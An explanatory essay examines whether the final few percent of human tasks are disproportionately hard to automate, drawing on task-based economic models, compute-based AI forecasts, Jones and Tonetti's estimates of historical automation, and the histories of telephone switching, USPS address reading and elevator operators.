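# Are the last few percent of human tasks disproportionately hard to automate?

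## What "the last few percent" means and how it is counted

Automation is the use of machines, including software, to do work that people did before. It usually moves through an occupation piece by piece, so economists describe production as a set of tasks, or units of work that a person or a machine can perform, and treat a job as a bundle of tasks. On this view, an economy can be 50% or 95% automated. The last few percent are the tasks that people still do when machines do nearly everything else. Whether those tasks take far more time, money or invention to automate than the earlier ones affects how long human work stays necessary and how much an economy gains from nearly complete automation.

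### The task view of production

The formal version of this view goes back to economist Joseph Zeira's *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998), which modelled inventions that save labour but require more capital. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), a review of the research that followed, uses the example of making a car. A firm has to design the car, obtain the parts, assemble them and weld them, and each of these tasks goes to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. A welding robot can fully replace a person at welding car parts without being able to replace a car worker. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work, which economists call the displacement effect. The product also becomes cheaper to make, which can raise demand for the tasks that people keep.

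Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue in *Automation and New Tasks* that innovation also creates tasks in which people have the advantage, which counteracts automation by bringing labour back into production. In *Tasks At Work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) followed 500 groups of US workers from 1980 to 2016. They found that when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its relative wage fell by 12%, while a 10% increase in new tasks was associated with a rise of 8.5%.

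"The last few percent" has a definite meaning only if the list of tasks is fixed. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, people's share of all tasks never shrinks to a few percent, even after every task on the original list has been automated. One solution is to freeze the list at some date. Another, used by Korinek and Suh (2024) in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, is to divide work into much smaller "atomistic" tasks. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did long before. At that level, innovation only recombines a fixed set of operations.

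### Feasible, profitable, adopted

A task is technically feasible for a machine if the machine can do it to the required standard, whatever the cost. That does not make it worth doing. In Zeira (2005), in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, a producer compares the two methods directly. Let the machine for a task consist of *m* units of capital, and let the manual method use *l* units of labour and *k* units of capital. With a wage *w* and a capital cost *R*, the producer mechanises when

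*Rm* ≤ *wl* + *Rk*.

The same machine can therefore pay for itself where wages are high and stand unsold where they are low.

Firms can also automate only part of a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far firms should automate 420 visual tasks, based on what it costs to train computer-vision systems to different levels of accuracy. For a firm acting alone, automation was worth the cost for about 11% of the pay for such work, and most of the saving came from systems that did part of a task and left the rest to a person. The share of pay worth automating rose sharply when one supplier could spread the development cost over every firm with the same task.

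Adoption, meaning the use of a machine in ordinary production, can lag further. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, compared its usage records with 2023 ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of which tasks a language model could speed up. In computer and mathematical occupations, the ratings put 94% of tasks within reach, while Claude's observed use covered 33%. Authorising drug refills, for example, was rated fully within reach, but Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. The company's explanations include legal constraints, special software and the need for a person to check the result. The 61-point gap is at best a rough measure of the lag, because the ratings measured whether a model could double the speed of a task, not whether it could take the task over, and the usage figures cover only one company's products. But *Economic Evaluations of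 Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap using a different method, in which a language model plays the worker, breaks each task into steps and estimates the time saved at each one. Some of the tasks with predicted savings showed little or no use of Claude.

A date for "100% automation" can thus refer to any of three events, possibly many years apart. Some forecasters choose a point between these events. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counts a task as one that AI can "readily" perform if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year of prioritising them.

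### Ninety-five percent of what?

Li and colleagues count 18,796 tasks in 1,016 occupations in the Labor Department's O\*NET database, the standard American catalogue of work. Five percent is about 940 tasks. O\*NET also divides work into 73,308 finer activities, and Korinek and Suh's atomistic tasks are smaller still. For example, "teach theories of economics" is one entry in O\*NET, but it includes preparing slides, answering questions, grading problem sets and noticing that a student is lost. Any percentage that comes from counting entries therefore depends on how the database's compilers divided up the work.

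A small example shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose a business needs ten tasks that together take 100 hours a week. Nine of them take 95 hours in total and cost $1,900 at $20 an hour. The tenth takes five hours of a specialist's time and costs $475 at $95 an hour. Machines then start doing the nine tasks for $19, a hundredth of their old wage bill, and the business keeps using the same amount of every task.

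| Weighting | Nine automated tasks | Tenth task, still human |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 90% | 10% |
| Hours before automation | 95% | 5% |
| Wages before automation | 80% | 20% |
| Total cost after automation | 4% | 96% |

The business is 95% automated measured by hours and 80% measured by wages, and nearly all of its money now goes to the specialist, whose task has not changed. Listing the specialist's work as ten smaller tasks would lower the share of tasks automated from 90% to 47%.

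The measured share of work automated depends on whether tasks are weighted as they were before automation or after it. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020 and keeps that weight fixed, while noting that the automated tasks' share of GDP will shrink once machines do them. Weights based on current working hours also shift as tasks are automated. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, discusses a remark made in May 2026 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that when AI does 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents may spend the whole day on strategy and clients, so a measure based on that lawyer's current hours would show no automation.

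How much the cost weights change depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When the price of a task falls by 1% relative to the others, producers use roughly σ percent more of it relative to them. The table assumes σ = 0, meaning that the business uses the tasks in fixed proportions. With σ = 0.5, a hundredfold fall in the price of the nine tasks leads the business to use ten times as much of them for each unit of the tenth. Its spending on the nine falls from $4 to 40 cents for every dollar spent on the specialist, whose share of cost rises to 71%. With σ = 1, the shares stay at 80% and 20%. With σ = 2, the business uses ten thousand times as much of the nine tasks for each unit of the tenth and spends $400 on them for every dollar on the specialist, whose share falls to a quarter of 1%.

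When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, every task is essential. More output from nine tasks cannot replace a missing tenth, so a small share of unautomated tasks can limit the output of a whole economy. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a value below 1, and Korinek and Suh generally do too.

### Three ways to be hard

"Harder" can refer to time: each further percentage point of automation takes more years than the one before. It can refer to resources, such as research, computing power or money per point. Or it can refer to the return, the cost of automating a task set against the value of the labour saved. These can come apart. Davidson's forecast from 2023, which the funder Open Philanthropy published, is a clear case. It asks what separates AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was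 10,000 times as much "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. If every ten points multiplied the requirement by the same factor, about 3.2, the step from 90% to 100% would add more compute than all the earlier steps together. Yet the median simulation crossed the whole gap in three years, because spending rises and AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The last points are very expensive and arrive quickly. (The simulation leaves out delays in deployment, so it has little bearing on adoption, and Davidson thought that anything from a tenfold to a hundred-million-fold gap was plausible.)

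Li and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a firm may permanently stop short of full automation even though no technical barrier prevents it. Raising a system's accuracy from good to near-perfect can cost orders of magnitude more, while the remaining labour savings shrink.

Firms tend to automate the cheapest tasks first, so the last tasks they automate will look hardest in hindsight, whether or not they are disproportionately hard. If automating the first of 100 tasks costs $1 million, the second $2 million, and so on up to $100 million, the last task costs only 1% more than the one before it, and the last five account for about 10% of the total cost. If each task instead costs 10% more than the one before it, costs rise steeply at the end, and the last five account for 38% of the total.

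Zeira orders tasks by the cost of their machines and assumes that this cost rises without limit towards the end of the list, reasoning that an engineer or a CEO is very hard to replace. That is a reasonable guess about engineers' work in 2005, but it is not evidence. To show that the last few percent are *disproportionately* hard, one has to show that difficulty rises more steeply near the end than it would from sorting alone.

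### Three candidate answers

The time it takes for the remaining share to halve is a convenient yardstick for comparing the possible answers.

If the last tasks are harder to automate than the rest, each halving of people's share of tasks takes longer than the one before. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) derive such a path in *Data-Driven Automation* from the way AI systems learn: doing a task generates data that make machines better at it, but each further batch of data helps less. If the stock of capital is fixed and tasks do not substitute too easily for one another, people's share of tasks (by count) eventually shrinks as a power of time. With the parameter value used in their illustrations, the share falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of time, so halving it multiplies the total elapsed time by sixteen. In their plotted example, the slowdown becomes visible at about 95% automation.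 Machines can do the remaining tasks, but people do them more cheaply. The fixed stock of capital is a strong restriction, because growth becomes explosive once capital can accumulate in the model.

If the last tasks are as hard to automate as the earlier ones, the share of tasks left to humans halves at a constant rate. In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period. At 5% a year, the remaining share takes one year to fall from 100% to 95% and thirteen and a half years to fall from 10% to 5%. This is a severe slowdown in percentage points per year, even though the halving time doesn't change. In a stricter sense of "equally hard", machines take over a constant number of percentage points each year, so the last five points take as long as any other five and the process has an end date.

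If accelerating technology makes the last tasks come more easily, each halving of the remaining share takes less time than the one before, and the share reaches zero on a definite date, even though each percentage point still takes more resources than the last. Davidson's simulations show this pattern. Korinek and Suh also reach a definite end date, but for a different reason. They argue that the human brain has finite computing capacity, so the complexity of human tasks may have a limit, which machines that keep improving will pass. In their two scenarios with such a limit, full automation is five and twenty years away.

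Rising cost per point is compatible with all of these answers, so it doesn't show which one is right. Early speed doesn't either. Korinek and Suh also simulate a path in which AI quickly takes over many cognitive jobs, followed by a long tail of harder tasks. Until the tail begins, that path can look just like acceleration.

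## How the spread of task difficulty sets the pace of the last steps

If machines improve at a steady pace, how fast they take over the remaining tasks depends on how the difficulty of those tasks is spread. Machines take over many tasks a year where the tasks are close together in difficulty, and few where they are far apart. Korinek and Suh's model is a simple formal version of this idea. Davidson's forecast also uses it, as does *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI.

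### A ranking and a rising threshold

Korinek and Suh give each atomistic task a complexity, *i*, and write Φ(*i*) for the fraction of tasks at or below that complexity. Either a machine or a person can do tasks with complexity below the automation index, *I*, and only a person can do the rest. The share of tasks that still need people is therefore 1 − Φ(*I*). This is a share of the number of tasks, and it refers to technical feasibility, not adoption. The index grows exponentially at a rate *g*, so its logarithm rises by the same amount every year. The timing of automation therefore depends on how tasks are spread over the *logarithm* of complexity.

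Complexity could stand for anything that makes a task hard for machines. Korinek and Suh prefer to interpret it as computation, the number of arithmetic operations a machine needs to carry out the task. Operations are easy to count, and their supply has grown at a regular pace. The performance of leading chips has doubled about every two years for six decades, and the computation that went into leading AI systems doubled about every six months in the decade before the paper. Ranking tasks by computation gives a different order from ranking them by how hard they feel to people. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation and a brain the equivalent of billions, while walking over uneven ground, which feels effortless, takes a machine a great deal of computation.

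The model's predictions depend mainly on whether task difficulty has an upper limit. Korinek and Suh's argument for a limit is that the brain has finite computing capacity, so no task a person completes can need more computation than the brain can perform in the time the task takes. Erdil and colleagues use Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, even a task that took a forty-year career of 2,000 hours a year would need at most roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

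This argument implies that some program could do the work with no more computation than the brain uses, but not that engineers can find that program, and finding it may take far more computation than running it. By one estimate that Erdil and colleagues cite, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in the first thirty years of life. Davidson's median guess for training an AI system to do all cognitive tasks, using the methods of 2020, is 10³⁶, or a trillion times as many. A limit on the computation that tasks require in principle is therefore a weak guide to how much developers will need with the methods they have.

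Computation may also be the wrong measure of difficulty for some tasks, because no amount of computing power would automate them. Korinek and Suh note that a distribution of task difficulty with no upper limit can represent work that society chooses to leave to people, such as parts of the work of priests, judges and lawmakers.

If task difficulty has a maximum, raising that maximum delays full automation less than one might expect. If the hardest task required a thousand times more computation, reaching it would take ten more doublings, which is five extra years if computation doubles every six months and twenty if it doubles every two years. Korinek and Suh do not calculate the maximum, however. They take the five- and twenty-year timelines in their two scenarios from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023, so the end dates are inputs to their model, not results.

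### What each shape implies

For the endless case, Korinek and Suh use a Pareto distribution, in which the share of tasks more complex than *i* is *i* to the power −λ. A smaller λ means that more tasks are extremely complex. Substituting the index for *i* gives the share of tasks left to people, which falls at a constant rate, λ*g*, where *g* is the index's growth rate. Going from 10% to 1% therefore takes as long as going from 100% to 10%. In the business-as-usual simulation, λ*g* is 1% a year, so each of those steps takes 230 years. The simulation starts with people doing 39% of tasks, and two centuries later they still do 5%.

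For the bounded case the formula is

1 − Φ(*I*) = (1 − log *I* / log *I*ₘₐₓ)^β,

where *I*ₘₐₓ is the complexity of the hardest task. Korinek and Suh set β = 1, which spreads tasks evenly over log complexity up to the ceiling. The remaining share then falls in a straight line, and the last 5% of tasks takes 5% of the time. But β = 1 is a choice, and the result depends heavily on it. With β = 3, tasks become sparser towards the ceiling, and the last 5% takes 37% of the time.

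The last steps slow much more if the distribution of task difficulty has a thicker upper tail than a Pareto distribution. Suppose the remaining share falls in inverse proportion to the distance climbed on the log scale, rather than by a constant fraction for each equal distance, as it does under Pareto. Going from 10% to 1% then takes ten times as long as going from 100% to 10%. The table compares four economies that each automate half of their tasks in the first ten years, with the index growing at a constant rate.

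| Spread of tasks over log complexity | Years until 10% remain | Until 5% remain | Until 1% remain | Until none remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, up to a ceiling (β = 1) | 18 | 19 | 19.8 | 20 |
| Sparser towards a ceiling (β = 3) | 26 | 31 | 38 | 48 |
| Pareto, no ceiling | 33 | 43 | 66 | never |
| Thicker than Pareto, no ceiling | 90 | 190 | 990 | never |

At year ten, these economies all have the same share of tasks left to automate, but they take between nine and 180 more years to reach the last 5%. On Farboodi, Koh and Xia's path, each halving of the remaining share multiplies the elapsed time by sixteen, so the share eventually falls more slowly than in any of these economies, though for a different reason.

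Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario mixes two of these shapes. Suppose 90% of tasks are spread evenly below a ceiling that machines reach in twenty years, while the other 10% follow a Pareto distribution, and the number of those left to people falls by 1% a year. After ten years people do 54% of all tasks, only four percentage points more than in the table's first row. After twenty years they do 8%, and the decline then slows so much that their share doesn't reach 5% until year 69. Korinek and Suh give law and culture as examples of what might hold back the automation of such tasks.

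These calculations assume that the index grows steadily. Every time in the table would be longer if growth in computing power slowed, and shorter if AI sped up its own development, as in Davidson's simulations. A slowdown near the end could therefore come from harder tasks or slower technical progress, and we couldn't tell which from the remaining share alone.

### Seventy years of American automation

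By one estimate, the share of tasks left to people has fallen at a nearly constant rate since 1950. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts the automated share of tasks in the US private business sector at 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people therefore fell from 67% to 45%, 28% and 19%, or by about 1.7% a year. The rate was 1.6% a year in the first period, 1.9% in the second and 1.7% in the third.

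Machines' share of tasks in American businesses grew by 0.9 percentage points a year before 1975 but by only 0.4 after 2000. A Pareto distribution of task difficulty would produce this slowdown, while a straight line fits it badly. If the earlier pace had continued, American businesses would have run out of human tasks in about 2026.

If the remaining share keeps shrinking at 1.7% a year, counting from 2023, it will fall from 19% to 5% in about 78 years (2101) and to 1% in about 173 years (2196). At 4% a year, it will reach 5% in 33 years (2056) and 1% in 74 years (2097). The faster rate has a precedent in computer and electronics manufacturing, for which Jones and Tonetti find a rate of 4.2% a year between 1987 and 2017.

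Four data points are too few to support a projection that far. A curve with a ceiling and β = 3 also passes within about two percentage points of all four shares, and on that curve people's share reaches 5% in 2073 and zero in 2163. The first 81% of tasks are weak evidence about the last 5%. Jones and Tonetti accept this and run their simulations of future growth with three different endings, including one in which machines never take over the last 3% of tasks.

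Their comparison of industries is weak evidence against the idea that the last tasks are much harder to automate. Computer and electronics manufacturing is the most automated sector they study, at more than 85% of tasks in recent years, and its unautomated share is also falling fastest. Retail is only about half automated, and its unautomated share has shrunk by 1.6% a year. If the last tasks in every industry were much harder than the earlier ones, one would expect the unautomated share to fall more slowly in the more automated industries. The evidence is weak because the industries differ in many other ways, including how quickly their machines improve.

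The bigger problem is that the automated shares come from Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes up what it finds. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to comb through the literature on each sector, but used the tool instead. It first listed a hundred or more tasks for each sector. Each task had to be essential, possible for a person to do, and already present at the start of the period. The tool then estimated what percentage of each task machines were doing in selected years, about a decade apart. The automated share is the average of these percentages, with every task counting equally.

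The fixed list avoids the problems that new tasks cause, but it leaves out any human work that has appeared since 1950. The choice of tasks also affects the automated share. The published prompt for motor vehicles includes an instruction not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanised, and listing more of these raises the share.

The smoothness of the series is also suspect. Good evidence on who or what performed a given task in 1957 must often be thin, and a language model that lacks evidence may fill in a plausible, steady trend. The near-constant rate, which is what favours the Pareto distribution, may therefore come partly from the language model.

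Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and their numbers preliminary. They plan to repeat it many times to check its consistency and add margins of error, which the March 2026 version lacks. In the meantime, they test their results by halving the measured rate. One of their main findings is that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs, but with the halved rate that lower bound drops to 0.1. Halving the rate would also double the waits above, to 157 years for the 5% mark and 346 years for the 1% mark.

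Even a perfect series would test Korinek and Suh's model only indirectly, because it would record what machines did, while the automation index tracks what they could do. Computing power also was not behind much of the automation of the 1950s. If the remaining share falls by 1.7% a year, it takes 41 years to halve. In that time, a chip that doubles in performance every two years improves more than a millionfold. If computation had been the only thing holding automation back, tasks would have to be spread extremely thinly over the log scale.

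### How much computation the last cognitive tasks need

AI forecasters assume a much smaller increase in difficulty. Davidson assumes that, with 2020 algorithms, training a system that can do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10³² operations and training one that can do all of them would take 10³⁶, ten thousand times as many. These figures measure the computation needed to build a system, whereas Korinek and Suh's measure the computation needed to run it on a task.

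In 2023 nobody had built a system at either point, so Davidson reasoned from analogies, which give very different estimates. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold. Brain size gives a much smaller estimate. A brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points, and extending that relationship to a brain ten times larger gives 120 more points. From this Davidson, who admits to "extrapolating heroically", gets a gap of ten- to a hundredfold.

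If the easiest fifth of tasks needs only training on problems that take seconds, while the rest needs training on problems that take months, the gap is more than 100,000-fold. But fitting an AI system into part of a job is often awkward, so a system good enough for firms to use on 20% of tasks may already be close to doing everything, which would narrow the gap. A gap of 10,000-fold is a compromise between these arguments.

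None of them concerns the spread of tasks between the two points. According to *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of the work, the requirements for the levels in between come from interpolation. If the interpolation is even on a log scale, going from 95% to 100% takes 1.8 times as much computation, but that number comes from the method, not from observing hard tasks.

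*GATE* has the same assumption in an explicit formula. Let *C* be the effective computation behind the best AI system, *T* the amount needed to automate every task, and *C*₀ the amount at which AI begins to automate tasks beyond an initial fraction *f*₀. Between *C*₀ and *T*, the automated fraction is

*f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (log *C* − log *C*₀) / (log *T* − log *C*₀).

This formula is Korinek and Suh's bounded case with β = 1, except that it starts from *f*₀. In the default settings, *f*₀ is 10%, *T* is about 3 × 10³⁶ operations and *C*₀ is a little over a millionth of that. Each tenfold increase in computation then automates another 15% of all tasks, and the last 5% takes about one doubling. That doubling adds more computation than all the earlier increases combined, but it is the same proportional increase that developers needed for each earlier 5%. Users of the model can therefore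 delay full automation by changing the settings, but they cannot make the last few percent harder than the rest with this formula.

In the model, the computation needed to run the systems does rise with difficulty, and the hardest task takes a billion times as much as the easiest. Character recognition sets the bottom of the range, and Carlsmith's figure for the brain, adjusted upwards, sets the top. The increase is again even on a log scale, so a task at the top takes only about 2.8 times as much computation to run as one at the 95% mark.

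Erdil and colleagues say they have only weak evidence for the size of the gap. They reasoned that AI might plausibly start to automate a substantial amount of work within a decade. On current trends, computation would increase 100,000-fold in that time, so they placed the start of the climb at that level. Their range for the gap is about 20,000-fold to 400-million-fold. The figure for *T* comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which compared AI training with the computation done by brains and by evolution. Davidson's framework extends the same report, so the two models' near-agreement on the top of the scale is not independent confirmation.

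*GATE* also ranks every task on a single scale. Erdil and colleagues list this as a limitation because it does not separate manual from cognitive work, and AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world. They add that the model leaves out the supply of training data, and that a shortage could delay the automation of complex tasks that depend on physical experiments, even when computation is plentiful.

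As of late 2026, only the lower end of these curves can be checked, and only roughly. Davidson warned that the percentage of cognitive tasks AI can perform would be hard to measure in practice. *GATE*'s default settings are easier to compare with events. They imply no AI automation beyond the initial 10% until effective training computation is about 70,000 times that of the largest training run at the start of 2025. Using more computation when running a system can make up for a factor of about 300, but a large gap remains.

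That start now looks too late. In March 2026, Anthropic found that observed use of Claude already covered a third of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations. This doesn't refute the default, because use is not the same as automation and those occupations are a small part of the economy.

An early start is equally consistent with two possibilities for the last few percent. The whole curve may lie too high on the scale of computation, in which case the final tasks will also be automated sooner than *GATE*'s defaults imply. Or the top may be where Cotra's estimate puts it, and the climb to it may span a wider range of computation. If AI began to automate further tasks at around 3 × 10²⁷ operations, for instance, the gap would be a billionfold instead of a millionfold, and each tenfold increase in computation would automate 10% of tasks instead of 15%.

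## Past automations that ran to the end, or nearly

Nobody can yet check a forecast of how AI will handle the last few percent of tasks, but older machines have already taken over all or nearly all of some tasks. Connecting telephone calls and reading the addresses on mail are two well-documented American examples. In both, people kept doing the last part of the work for decades, for reasons that often had little to do with its difficulty.

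### Connecting telephone calls

Operators on early telephone networks connected each call by hand, plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this in 1889. AT&T, whose Bell System came to provide most American telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, on November 8, 1919, according to AT&T's *100 years ago*. Its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, switched to dial in June 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company archives, newspapers and census records to explain why the company took thirty years to start and another fifty-nine to finish.

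Some of the delay in starting was technical. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s brought neither real savings nor better service, and machines needed about another decade to match operators' speed and accuracy. But the rest of the business also depended on operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers in difficulty. Dial service therefore required new telephones, new directories, rewired exchanges and sometimes new buildings, as well as new ways to bill customers and handle emergencies. Regulators had to approve new rates. AT&T used newspapers, radio and film previews to teach the public to dial, which some customers resented having to do. Telephone numbers were also an obstacle, because a number in a large city consisted of the name of an exchange and four digits, and a dial could send only digits. AT&T put letters beside the digits so that callers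 could dial the start of the exchange's name.

A small model in the same paper shows why a firm in this position might not automate gradually. Several departments each have their own task, and all rely on one shared task, here call switching. Automating the shared task lowers a department's unit cost by α/2, and so does automating the department's own task. The department saves a further β if it uses the same method, manual or mechanical, for both. Automating switching alone therefore gains α/2 and loses β. If β is larger than α/2, this doesn't pay even when the machine is free. Automating everything gains α and keeps β, but the firm must buy machines for every department. The likely result is a long period of little change, followed by many changes at once.

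This explains the late start better than the slow finish. AT&T eventually had a standard procedure for converting an exchange, but repeating it in town after town took most of six decades.

### Why small towns came last

Larger cities generally converted to dial service earlier. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had dial service in at least part of the city, compared with 79% of those ranked 51 to 100, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Cities that first got it between 1921 and 1925 had an average of 117,000 adults in 1910, compared with 9,000 for those that first got it between 1936 and 1940. Cities where more young women worked, a rough sign that potential operators were scarce, did not convert earlier than others of the same size.

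The paper's explanation starts from the number of possible connections. A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 of them. If serving each one costs *c* by hand and *c*′ by machine, automatic switching saves about

(*c* − *c*′) × *Q*² / 2.

A city with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion possible connections, and a town with 1,000 has half a million. The city has 45 times as many subscribers but would save about 2,000 times as much by converting. Conversion pays only when the savings exceed its fixed cost, so the machines had to become much better or cheaper before they were worth installing in the town. In 1940, 43.5% of Americans lived in rural areas, so there were many such places. Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it was converted. There is no sign that local calls in these places were harder to connect than calls elsewhere.

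The square probably exaggerates the difference, because operators handled only the calls people actually made, not every possible call. Across the industry, employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before Bell had any dial service, even though the number of telephones grew fivefold. These are national figures, though, and much of the growth may have come from new exchanges rather than larger ones. The city data end in 1940, so the explanation for the last 38 years is an extrapolation.

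AT&T's early rivals fit this account less well. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) describes how independent companies, mostly in small towns and rural areas, adopted automatic switching first. Strowger's system was in commercial use in La Porte, Indiana, by 1892. With automatic switching, a small company didn't have to pay operators to staff a switchboard all night. Big cities were at a disadvantage because, with the equipment of the time, each additional customer cost more to connect than the one before. Small exchanges were therefore technically among the easiest to automate. AT&T left many of them until last because its most urgent problem was in the cities, where manual service was becoming unmanageable and the company feared running out of operators.

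Telephone automation also took decades to finish in countries without AT&T's form of regulation. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991. State postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries. They were monopolies too, however, so the comparison can't show whether competing companies would have finished sooner.

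The Bell system's sixty-year conversion from manual to dial telephones shows no sign that the last manual exchanges lasted longer than a steady rate of decline would imply. Dial's share of Bell telephones rose from 32% in 1930 to 60% in 1940, so the manual share fell from 68% to 40%, a rate at which it would halve every 13 years. At that rate, about 5% of Bell telephones would still have needed an operator for local calls in 1978, the year the last of them disappeared. Neither the 1930s nor the 1940s was typical, because the Depression slowed conversion in the first decade and a wartime copper shortage almost stopped it in the second.

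Some calls were harder to automate. Operators in cities with dial service still handled long-distance calls, requests for information and emergencies. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the switch to dial cut the number of operators by more than a third. Those who remained were about a year and a half older on average, which Feigenbaum and Gross see as a sign that the remaining calls needed more skill or experience. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested that no machine in the foreseeable future would handle the whole variety of operators' calls, from conference calls to long-distance calls from telephone booths. According to Price, the country had about 342,000 operators at mid-century, fewer than 250,000 in 1960 and 40,000 in 1984. In 2019 the telecommunications industry employed 1,460 operators.

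People therefore still handled the harder calls after Catalina's switchboard was gone, but most of the jobs disappeared within twenty years of Baker's forecast. A witness at Congressional hearings in 1940 had made the opposite mistake, warning that telephone service would be completely mechanised in a few years.

### Reading addresses on mail

The US Postal Service (USPS) has used machines to read addresses for decades. When a machine can't read one, it sends a picture of the envelope or package to a remote encoding centre, where a worker called a keyer reads the address and types it in. The first centre opened in Salt Lake City in 1994 with an expected life of ten years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). Within three years there were 55 centres, and in 1997 they processed 19 billion images. The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers'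 union, reports that the centres once employed about 32,000 keyers.

The machines could read fewer than half of the addresses they processed in the 1990s and about 99% by 2024, according to USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone*. The other 54 centres had closed by 2014, but Salt Lake City still had more than 730 employees in 2024 and received 2.3 million images a day. It was still operating in July 2025, 21 years after its expected closing date, when CBS News visited for *When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting* (2025).

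Better machines and a decline in handwritten letters both reduced the keyers' work, and USPS's figures make it possible to roughly separate the two effects. According to USPS's *Postal Facts*, machines read nearly 98% of hand-addressed letters and 99.5% of machine-printed mail. They would read about 98% even if every letter were hand-addressed, so almost all of the increase in the share read by machine, from below 50%, must come from better machines.

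The decline of handwriting matters more for the number of letters the machines can't read. A hand-addressed letter is about four times as likely as a printed one to be unreadable to the machine, so a household that starts printing its labels removes about three-quarters of the work it can be expected to create for the keyers. One that sends an email instead removes all of it. Still, the machines seem to have been the main cause of the recent decline in the keyers' work as well. The centre's daily average fell from 4.7 million images in 2021 to 3 million in 2022, a drop of 36%. First-Class Mail, which includes personal letters, fell by 5% in fiscal 2025, according to USPS. Handwritten letters may be declining faster than that, but probably not by a third in a single year.

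The share of letters that machines can read has barely changed in a decade. It was 99% in 2015, The Salt Lake Tribune reported. If the unread share fell from 50% in the mid-1990s to 1% in 2015, it halved about every three and a half years. At that rate, machines would have been reading 99.8% of letters by 2024. Rounding could hide some progress, since 98.6% and 99.4% both round to 99%, but the second leaves fewer than half as many letters unread. The exact level is also uncertain. CBS News reported that about 75,000 of the 3 million pieces a day at the Salt Lake City sorting plant, or 2.5%, needed another look because of illegible addresses. Still, the lack of clear progress beyond 99% is better evidence that the last few percent are hard to automate than anything in the history of local telephone switching.

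The centre's manager said that as machines took the easier mail, keyers were left with images that took longer to decipher. Some of this mail has bad handwriting, in which an N could be an R. Some people write the lines of an address in the wrong order, or a printer breaks them in the wrong places. Other envelopes lack the necessary information, as when a child addresses one to "Grandma". The Postal Record describes an envelope addressed to a yellow house across from a gas station and next to a drugstore. Better handwriting recognition could not have located the house, but the envelope had a ZIP code, so the keyer sent it to the local post office in the hope that someone there would know the house.

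Automating the remaining addresses would also save little money. Keyers in 2022 had to process an address every 4.1 seconds, so 2.3 million images a day take about 2,600 hours of work. At an assumed cost of $30 an hour, that comes to $29 million a year, less than 0.05% of what USPS earned from First-Class Mail, marketing mail and packages in fiscal 2025. A better reading machine could save at most that amount. Its mistakes would also cost money, and keyers are a cheap way to avoid them.

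The Salt Lake City centre also survived by taking on other work. Its staff read packages, because machines could read only about 80% of them in 2015, compared with 99% of letters. They also process change-of-address forms and customs declarations, and have labelled images for training AI. Counting jobs at the centre would therefore overestimate how much of the original task was left. Canada Post, by contrast, decided after its representatives visited an American centre to require customers to print their addresses instead of hiring people to read them.

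### Elevators, cotton and strawberries

Elevator operators lost their work much faster once the change began. Passengers could already run some small elevators by push button around 1900, but office towers kept operators, who controlled the speed, lined the car up with the floor and worked the doors. Many passengers also distrusted a car without an operator. In 1945 a strike by elevator operators and other building workers in New York showed owners how much they depended on these workers. Around 1950, manufacturers began to sell systems that ran a whole bank of elevators automatically. The share of new American elevators installed without operators rose from roughly one in eight in 1950 to about nine in ten in 1959. The economist James Bessen later looked for occupations in the 1950 census that automation had since eliminated, and found only elevator operators.

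Those shares refer to new elevators. Operators in older buildings kept their jobs until the owner replaced the equipment, and a few New York apartment buildings still employed operators in the 2010s. Their work was no harder to automate than the work of the operators who had already been replaced. An owner could also convert a building without requiring anyone else to change a telephone, a directory or a billing system.

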